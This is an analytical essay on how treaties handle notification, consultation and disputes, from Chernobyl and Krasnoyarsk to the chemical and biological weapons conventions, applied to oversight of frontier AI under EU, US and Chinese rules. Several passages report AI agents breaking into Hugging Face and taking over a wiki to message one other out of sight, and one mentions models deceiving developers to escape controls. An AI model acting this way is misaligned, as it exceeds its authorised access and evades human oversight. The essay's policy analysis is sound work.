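States adopted the Early Notification Convention in September 1986 in response to the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union had initially concealed. The reactor exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union acknowledged it publicly only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The convention entered into force that October. After an accident, a party must notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency,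 give the time, place and nature of the accident, and promptly answer their further questions. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although a state may report them voluntarily.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, but no state reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant there was the source. Since the concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply. As in 1986, other countries learned of the release because the radiation crossed their borders.

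AI incidents sometimes leave comparable traces. Hugging Face independently detected the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to the European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. Even so, almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. A model that shows a dangerous capability in a laboratory test leaves no trace abroad, so foreign governments would not know to ask about it.

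These cases probably make information duties look worse than they are. Governments tend to invoke formal clauses publicly when relations are already bad and the accused state has the most to hide, while questions that clear up honest misunderstandings rarely make the news. The cases support the narrower conclusion that a deadline can speed up a willing state's answer but can't make an unwilling state tell the truth.

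### A request with a fine behind it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026 over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the AI Act requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to assess its compliance, and the provider "shall supply" it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

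Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

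The Commission used the power almost immediately, sending its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen discussed the requests in an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety requests asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

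On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, but did not name them (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)). Virkkunen later said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission can therefore ask American and Chinese developers safety questions that the US and Chinese governments have not promised to answer for each other.

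It is less clear than the headlines suggested how binding the first requests were. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under another part of the AI Act, which covers certain AI systems instead of models, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request and risk a fine only if they give a misleading answer. The articles on models make no such distinction, and their wording requires the provider to answer and makes failure to do so punishable. In practice, the Commission seems to plan a gentler approach. Euractiv reports that it can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

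Imposing a fine also takes time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, and gives it at least 21 days to respond before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening proceedings if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the rules and there is a risk of serious damage.

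The Commission can also check a company's answer by evaluating the model, either itself or through independent experts, and it can demand access to source code and model weights. A company that gives a false answer therefore risks being found out and penalized, whereas Russia faced neither risk under paragraph 2 of Article IX.

Before August the Commission was in a much weaker position. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model. The new power lets the Commission insist on more, but it is too early to say how good the answers are.

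The duty to volunteer information remains a weak point even in the EU. In 2026, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to each other there over two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

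The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident involved no theft and no demonstrated harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. The reporting duty also starts only when a company places a model on the market, which The Next Web identifies as another gap. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased research model. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the duty may still have applied to that incident. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it owed the Commission no report.

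### A government can only pass on what it knows

Governments often own or closely license the facilities covered by the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear accidents. With frontier AI, private companies hold the test results and logs, and usually employ the only people who can interpret them. A state that promises to share this information with other states can therefore share only what it has the power to obtain from its own companies.

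In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026), Lee and Hedlin apply this point to the planned US–China incident channel. They argue that the channel can't work yet because neither American nor Chinese companies supply the information it would need. They write that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that two bills that might have changed this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting mechanisms but cannot impose them.

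They see a different problem in China than in the United States, where the government lacks the authority to require reports. The Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies, but it has divided oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records, so the government has trouble combining its authority with their expertise.

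This account of US federal law seems right. A 2023 executive order required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The newer order that Brookings describes creates a framework for companies to work with the government on model risks, but not a general duty to report incidents. The revocation is also a warning to treaty drafters, because a channel that relies on one president's order can stop receiving information when the next president takes office.

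State law fills more of the gap than Lee and Hedlin's brief mention of it suggests. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California may pass these reports to the federal government, so Washington could learn of an incident this way. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

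The California definition is narrow, however. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a Chinese company and only read its files might fit none of these categories, although it would meet Triolo's suggested trigger for the US–China channel.

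China's rules cover the effects of an incident better than its origins. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is affected. If an AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital's network, the authorities should hear about it quickly, but they might not hear about a model that showed the same ability in a test.

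Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules on generative AI apply mostly to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms. A separate framework covers models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, but it is only guidance. Lee and Hedlin write that China's internet regulator has recently "required" safety tests and protection against loss of control. If they mean this framework, they overstate how binding it is. Zhao adds that releasing a model's weights for download may not clearly count as providing a public service, so developers that do this might escape some of the binding rules.

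Lee and Hedlin recommend mandatory testing and independent audits in the United States. For China, they recommend a clearer division of labour among agencies, with the internet regulator setting the reporting rules and technical bodies validating the tests. Each country could make its changes without the other's consent.

Domestic and international deadlines also have to be compatible. Suppose the two governments copied the ten-day rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and China asked about an incident on the day a Californian company discovered it. The company could lawfully wait until the fifteenth day to report it, so on the tenth day the US government could truthfully reply that it knew of no incident. If an agreement obliged governments to share only what they already have, they would even have an incentive to ask their companies for less information. To avoid that, the parties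 would have to promise each other to collect the information.

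## What does a duty to consult deliver?

A government can meet a deadline for written answers without answering the questions, as Russia and its accusers each claimed the other had done in the Navalny case. A duty to consult brings officials face to face, so the government raising the concern can ask follow-up questions, show evidence and suggest a remedy. Sceptics dismiss consultation because a state that is breaking an agreement can discuss the problem for years without changing anything.

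The duty to consult takes several forms. Two governments can set up a standing commission that meets regularly to handle problems under a treaty. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a party has to request a consultative meeting. In a multilateral committee, any member can raise a concern about another member's conduct. Many treaties also require states to consult or negotiate before one takes the other to a panel or court.

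### Standing commissions between rivals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could discuss compliance and "ambiguous" situations. Delegations of diplomats, officers and technical experts met privately in Geneva, usually twice a year. They exchanged information voluntarily and had no power to inspect anything or rule on a breach.

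The commission was good at clearing up vague rules. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years fell into grey areas, and the two sides dealt with them through agreed statements. For example, the treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. In the mid-1970s the United States complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar during missile tests. Soviet officials denied breaking the treaty, but the activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on what the phrase meant. Because the talks were private, the Soviet Union could change its behaviour without admitting a violation.

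In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help defend the whole country against missiles. The US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar broke the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but according to a classified US report it could not do that.

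The commission could not settle this kind of disagreement. In 1985 Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said the real problem was violations (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). But Perle's own government had also weakened it. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there even harder.

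By August 1988 the U.S. government had been demanding a correction for more than five years, in the commission and through other diplomatic channels (U.S. government, 1988). Ministers had taken over much of the bargaining. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a U.S. State Department memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, lists options he had discussed with Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, such as dismantling the radar and building a space facility on the site. According to Asia Times, Washington also began tying progress in nuclear arms talks to the radar, and it held out when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the station into an international space research centre.

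In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty and that the leadership had known this for some time (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Soviet Union had started to dismantle it by the time of the 1991 US compliance report, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*.

The admission therefore came more than six years after the first complaint. A new Soviet leadership and the pressure on the arms talks probably did more to produce it than the commission did. The delay was tolerable because large radars take years to build and this one never became operational. Governments arguing about an AI training run that lasts a few months would need an answer much sooner.

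The 2010 New START treaty, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. It normally met at least twice a year, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Statement on the Postponement of the Meeting*, but the pandemic interrupted its meetings. The two governments also paused on-site inspections in March 2020. They planned to hold talks in Cairo from 29 November 2022 on restarting the inspections.

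Russia called off the meeting the day before it was due to start. The Arms Control Association reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited American failures to implement the treaty fully, as well as the war in Ukraine, but called this "not a cancellation, but a postponement". Russia then refused to set a new date. On 31 January 2023, the US State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance, mainly because Russia was blocking inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The department also found that Russia had missed the treaty's deadline for convening the commission.

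That deadline had some value because anyone can see whether a meeting took place. If a state refuses to attend, the other side can prove the breach without inspectors. But Russia stayed away even though its breach could be proved. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States later withheld data and notifications as countermeasures, so each side knew less about the other's weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026, apparently without another meeting of the commission.

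**Incidents at sea.** US and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set procedures for operating close together. It also prohibited simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two navies agreed to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

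The first review led within a year to a protocol covering merchant ships. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) credits the trust between the heads of the two delegations, and reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. The yearly reviews were probably not the only cause, since the rules themselves and better relations during the 1970s must also have helped. But the reviews let naval officers discuss real encounters with people who understood them, and then tell their own captains what to stop doing.

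The agreement set no fixed minimum distance between vessels, and the conflict between fixed distances and general rules of conduct was still unresolved 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. At American insistence, the agreement also had no rules for encounters between submarines. The reviews continued through several changes of government, despite some breaks of several years. The two navies missed 2020 because of the pandemic but met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

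### Complaints in a committee

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses consultation far more often than any arms control treaty. Its members must notify each other of many new product rules and health standards that could affect trade. If one government thinks another's rule unfairly blocks its exports, it can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee on technical barriers to trade or the committee on food safety and animal and plant health. The other government is expected to explain its rule and may decide to amend or postpone it, but the committee does not rule on who is right.

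According to a WTO monitoring report, members discussed 201 concerns in the technical committee and 79 in the health committee in the year to mid-October 2025. Only 11 of the technical committee's concerns and 10 of the health committee's were persistent problems that members had discussed at least 16 times. Some have lasted for decades. Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025) reports that members had raised concerns about import restrictions over BSE, or mad cow disease, 53 times since June 2004.

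The number of concerns the committees resolve is harder to determine. In 2024, members discussed 80 concerns in the health committee, 23 of them new, and reported 41 as resolved. The 41 may include old complaints that nobody had mentioned for years, so 41 out of 80 is not a reliable success rate. The Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees both committees, also hears concerns itself. Members have reported nearly half of the concerns raised there since 1995 as partly or fully resolved, according to the WTO's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve notifications* (2025).

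Few concerns become formal disputes. Since 1995 members have raised well over a thousand concerns in the two committees, but only about a hundred disputes have cited either of the agreements the committees oversee. Some of those disputes did not begin as committee concerns, so probably fewer than one in ten concerns escalate. Some of the concerns that went no further are still unresolved, because a small exporter may drop a complaint when it can't afford a case.

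### Consultation as the first step of a dispute

A formal WTO dispute also begins with consultations, but on a strict timetable. The accused government must reply within ten days and start talks within thirty. If it misses either deadline, the complainant can immediately ask for a panel to judge the case, instead of normally having to wait sixty days after requesting consultations. The accused government can block the panel once, but at the next meeting the members establish it unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to.

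By the end of 2023, members had requested consultations in about 620 disputes, and roughly two-fifths of these had not reached a panel. Some were settled, but in others the complainant gave up or the accused member quietly changed its rule. The share of disputes that stop at consultation therefore overstates how often talks succeed, though it shows that many governments find some way to avoid a ruling.

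The threat of a WTO ruling has weakened since December 2019. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel reports, until it had too few members to take a case. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by lodging an appeal that nobody will hear. Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

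New requests for consultations fell from nearly 40 in 2018 to 5 in 2020, and have remained low. The appeal court's paralysis is probably not the only cause, since US steel and aluminium tariffs had made 2018 an unusually busy year. Meanwhile, the committees have become busier. In March 2026 the health committee reviewed a record 76 concerns, according to the WTO's *Members review record SPS trade concerns; group weighs transparency challenges, solutions* (2026). Some governments may be turning to the committees because litigation has become less useful. But members also had many measures to raise concerns about, having submitted 2,147 notifications of new or changed health measures in 2024. Either way, the committees have kept working without a functioning appeal court.

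### What a court can do about a failure to consult

The Pulp Mills case shows how little a state may lose by skipping consultation. Argentina and Uruguay share the River Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty sets out what either state must do before approving a project that could damage the river. The state must first inform a joint river commission, which has 30 days for a preliminary assessment. If the commission finds a risk of significant damage or can't decide, the state must notify its neighbour. If the two disagree about the project, they have 180 days to negotiate before either can go to the International Court of Justice.

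Uruguay gave two pulp mills their first environmental permits in October 2003 and February 2005 without informing the commission, which had asked for the information several times. It then authorised construction before the negotiating period had ended. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. By then one of the mills had been operating for more than two years.

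Argentina wanted the mill dismantled and its losses compensated, but got neither. By eleven votes to three, the court found that Uruguay had not broken the treaty's rules on protecting the river. It also noted that the treaty did not bar Uruguay from building after negotiations failed in February 2006. The court therefore decided that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy.

In *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard call the court's distinction between procedural and substantive duties artificial and blame it for ruling out compensation. Three of the judges also objected to the separation. The criticism is reasonable, because notification was meant to let Argentina influence the project before Uruguay approved it, and a declaration years later could not restore that chance. But the treaty's drafters had also left a gap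 by not prohibiting construction while the court considered the case. An AI agreement that required notice before a large training run would need to prohibit training while a dispute was being decided, or the developer could finish before anyone ruled on whether its government had given notice.

The ruling did have some practical effect. It confirmed that both countries had to let the river commission monitor the mill, and later in 2010 they agreed on joint scientific monitoring.

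In the **MOX Plant** case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to consult while their dispute was still going on. Ireland objected to a new plant at Sellafield, on England's Irish Sea coast, which would make nuclear fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX). In November 2001 it asked the tribunal to suspend the plant's authorisation and stop related shipments of radioactive material until a separate arbitral tribunal could take over the case.

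On 3 December, 24 days after the request, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided the situation was not urgent enough for those measures. Its *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) instead required the two governments to consult "forthwith", exchange information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and, as appropriate, devise measures to prevent pollution. Each government also had to report on its compliance within two weeks.

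In June 2003, the arbitral tribunal in *The MOX Plant Case* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2003) found that cooperation had increased since the order but might not always have been as timely or effective as it could have been. One cause was that the two governments had no secure arrangements for coordinating all the agencies involved. The tribunal recommended that they set up such arrangements and asked for two more compliance reports that autumn.

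In December 2004, Ireland and the UK signed an agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents. It also covers lesser incidents likely to cause an unauthorised release of radioactivity (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2004). According to a ministerial statement to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2005), a wider package gave Ireland's radiological institute access to the UK's radiation monitoring system and allowed the institute and the Irish police to visit Sellafield. The minister described this access as a substantial advance on the position before the case (Oireachtas, 2005).

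Irish ministers had an incentive to present the litigation as a success. By June 2006 the government had spent about €2.637 million on this case and a related one about documents (Oireachtas, 2006). Ireland had failed to obtain the confidential information it sought in the documents case, and the European Court of Justice had just ruled that it had broken EU law by taking the United Kingdom to the arbitral tribunal. Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 6 Terminating Proceedings*, 2008). The plant stayed open until 2011, when its British owner closed it for commercial reasons. The new arrangements outlasted the lawsuit, however, and a minister told the Oireachtas (2008) that they were working well.

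### When talking is enough

These cases differ in how often the parties met, who took part, whether they spoke in private, and what the complainant could do next.

| Case | Regular meetings? | Who talked? | In private? | What could follow failed talks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague ABM Treaty rules | Yes | Diplomats and technical experts | Yes | Distrust of the treaty as a whole | Agreed definitions, sometimes after years |
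| Krasnoyarsk | Yes | The same delegations, then ministers | Partly; the accusations became public | No progress on new arms agreements | Admission after six years |
| New START, 2022–23 | Until 2021 | Nobody; Russia would not meet | Not applicable | A finding of non-compliance, then countermeasures | No meeting |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes, with gaps | Naval officers | Mostly | Retaliation at sea | Fewer incidents |
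| WTO committees | Yes | Trade officials and regulators | No; members keep a public record | A formal dispute | Many concerns resolved, some stuck for decades |
| Pulp Mills | A river commission existed, but Uruguay bypassed it | Diplomats and a joint technical group | Partly | A court case | A declaration, then joint monitoring |
| MOX Plant | After the tribunal's order | Officials, regulators and police | Partly | Further orders from a tribunal | Notification and site visits |

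Regular meetings gave both sides a reason to behave well, because a delegation that lied one year would face the same people the next. Technical staff could also find solutions that politicians might have missed, such as a shared definition of a missile test. But the New START commission had regular meetings, technical staff and confidentiality, and Russia still stopped attending. These conditions helped governments that already wanted a solution, but neither they nor a deadline for written answers could make an unwilling government cooperate.

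Confidentiality matters most when the facts are secret or an admission would be embarrassing. Ireland offered to keep British information about Sellafield confidential, and a government asking about another country's AI models would probably have to make the same offer. WTO members can argue more openly because the rules they complain about are usually public.

A credible next step after consultation matters most when the accused state benefits from continuing. Neither navy gained much from a collision, so the two could reduce incidents without a court or formal penalties. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in the Krasnoyarsk radar and conceded only when the dispute threatened something it wanted more. Even a court may not be enough if all it can do is declare a breach after the mill is running.

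Consultation can therefore help resolve accidents, misunderstandings and disputes over vague rules, but on its own it usually does little about deliberate violations. The US–China dialogue on AI could start with accidents and misunderstandings by having technical staff review incidents together, much as the two navies did. A limit on training would need faster procedures, because a commission that met twice a year could miss an entire training run. Either side would need the right to call a meeting within days, and the other would need to lose something it valued if it refused to attend.

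## What happened when rarely used dispute mechanisms were invoked?

If consultation fails, some treaties let a state take its complaint to a body that can investigate or rule on it. WTO members have done this hundreds of times, but governments have rarely used the equivalent procedures in treaties on weapons, aviation and human rights. Some procedures went unused for decades, and their weaknesses became obvious only when a government filed a complaint.

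| Procedure | How often have states used it? | Who decides? | Can the accused state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative meeting, Biological Weapons Convention | Twice, in 1997 and 2022 | All participants, by consensus | Yes |
| Complaint to the UN Security Council, Biological Weapons Convention | Once, in 2022 | The Council's 15 members | Only if it or an ally has a veto |
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Never, as of July 2025 | Inspectors report the facts, and member states judge them | Not lawfully, unless three quarters of the Executive Council stop it |
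| Dispute before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization | About ten times since 1952 | The council's member states, by majority | No, but it can appeal |
| Complaint between states, UN racial discrimination convention | Three times, all in 2018 | A conciliation commission, which can only recommend | No, but it can ignore the recommendations |

### Two meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention

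The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Article V only commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under a procedure the parties worked out at conferences in 1986 and 1991, a party can ask the treaty's depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to convene a formal consultative meeting of all parties. According to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, the meeting can resolve a dispute only by consensus, so the accuser and the accused both have to accept the conclusion.

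Cuba made the first request. In December 1996 it found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. It blamed a US anti-narcotics plane equipped for spraying. The plane had flown over the island with permission in October and had apparently released a cloud of smoke. Cuba asked the United States for an explanation on 26 December, rejected the answer it received in February, and took the matter to the UN Secretary-General. In May the US State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". Cuba invoked Article V on 30 June 1997.

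The BWC parties met in Geneva for three days in August. The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some governments thought there had been too little time to resolve everything, while others considered that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, said that the flight and the infestation had both clearly happened but that the meeting could not establish a causal link. The parties then allowed a month for written comments from national experts, and twelve states sent some. On 15 December, almost a year after Cuba's first question, Soutar reported that he could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was complex and so much time had passed.

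Cuba had asked for an investigation, but the United States opposed one because it thought its own explanations were sufficient. Zanders points out that the United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis to determine where the insects came from. The analysis might have cleared the United States if it was innocent, whereas the meeting left the accusation standing.

Russia made the second request 25 years later, a few months after invading Ukraine. It claimed that Ukrainian laboratories were doing military biological research with US funding. On 13 June 2022 it sent the United States a diplomatic note asking for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were nearly unreadable, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this and, on 29 June, requested a consultative meeting. It does not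 seem to have consulted Ukraine first.

The meeting opened on 26 August and did most of its work from 5 to 9 September, with 89 parties present. Russia mainly raised points about a US patent, the germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a drone that could supposedly spray aerosols, and the American funding. Ukraine and the United States responded to these points, but according to Zanders, Russia kept raising new ones.

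In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos sorted the participants in the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting by their statements. Only Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine had violated the convention. Eight states said Russia had raised questions that deserved answers, 42 rejected the allegations, 12 supported the consultation procedure without taking sides, and 25 left no public record of their view. Even so, the meeting's *Final report* (2022) states only that "No consensus was reached". A majority vote would probably have favoured the United States and Ukraine, but the consensus rule let Russia prevent that outcome. The rule therefore protects governments that make false accusations as well as those that violate the convention.

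### Russia's complaint to the Security Council

Under Article VI of the BWC, a party that "finds" another party in breach may complain to the UN Security Council and should include all possible evidence. The Council "may" then start an investigation, and all parties must cooperate with it. Nobody had used Article VI before 2022, and the parties had never agreed how an investigation would work.

According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October, arguing that the United States and Ukraine had not provided the "necessary explanations". It attached a draft resolution that would have created a commission of all 15 Council members and required a report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, but not Ukraine. Lentzos notes that the draft did not specify who would lead the commission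 or how it would gather evidence.

When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China supported the draft, the United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed it, and the other ten members abstained, so it received only two of the nine votes it needed. According to Zanders, the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records their differing reasons. Ireland and Albania saw no credible evidence. Mexico thought it unrealistic to set up a commission and receive its report within 28 days. Norway objected that the complainant had drafted the resolution itself, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to apply Article VI before setting a precedent.

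It is unclear whether the three opponents could have vetoed the draft if it had won nine votes. Zanders considers the vote procedural, which would have ruled out a veto, but the legal experts of at least one permanent member disagreed. Permanent members could certainly veto a decision that one of them had broken the convention.

Nobody investigated the allegations between Russia's first note and the vote, a period of less than five months. UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had no mandate or capacity to look for one. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia had not alleged use. Even an approved commission would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter its territory. Russia had also held some of the laboratories and their documents for months, so investigators could not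 have ruled out tampering.

The dispute then spread to the convention's review conference that December, where Russia blocked any mention of the two procedures. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that the conference had to drop its usual article-by-article assessment of the treaty because delegations could not reach consensus on what the assessment should contain.

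### The inspection that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accuser much more power. Under Article IX, any party can demand a challenge inspection at any location in another party's territory, and the other party may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, this takes a three-quarter majority, or 31 of the council's 41 members. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

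The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the suspected site, where it may restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors can stay for 84 hours, or longer if the accused state agrees, and must finish their report within 30 days. The whole procedure could therefore take about six weeks.

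No party had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any party requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other emergency procedure. When five European states accused Russia in 2026 of killing Navalny with a neurotoxin, they requested clarification instead.

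The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, including with real chemical agents, but many governments have not made the practical arrangements for one. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. These gaps could delay an inspection and make it less useful.

Several risks seem to have discouraged states from requesting inspections. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. Iran could have responded by demanding one at an American military site or chemical company. The United States would also have had to explain its suspicion, which might have revealed how it collected its intelligence. Iran would have had about five days to remove evidence between the notice and the inspectors' entry. If the inspectors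 then found nothing, Iran could have presented the result as proof that it had complied.

Governments also found easier ways to get evidence. After the poisonings of Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020, the United Kingdom and Germany invited OPCW experts to take samples on their own territory or from the victim, which Russia could not prevent. The samples could identify the poison used, but not what was happening inside a Russian laboratory.

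### How the OPCW's members dealt with Syria

Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examines the option of requesting one after the attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, which killed 43 people. Russia, Syria's ally, could not have stopped an inspection with its single vote in the Executive Council. But inspectors in a war zone would have depended on the Syrian government and Russian forces for their safety.

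The OPCW already had a Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, created in 2014 with the government's consent. It could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A separate body, set up in 2015 and run jointly with the UN, could name perpetrators, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In Douma, security problems delayed the Fact-Finding Mission's first site visit until two weeks after the attack.

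In June 2018 the United Kingdom and its allies took the question of who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria to a special session of all parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Decisions there needed a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no country had a veto. The parties voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

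In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities, and asked the OPCW's director-general to report on Syria's compliance within 100 days. According to The Trench, a disarmament research site, the government had to either admit to major lies or continue them, and it continued them. In its second report, on 12 April 2021, the team blamed Syrian forces for another attack, at Saraqib. Nine days later the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW's main bodies.

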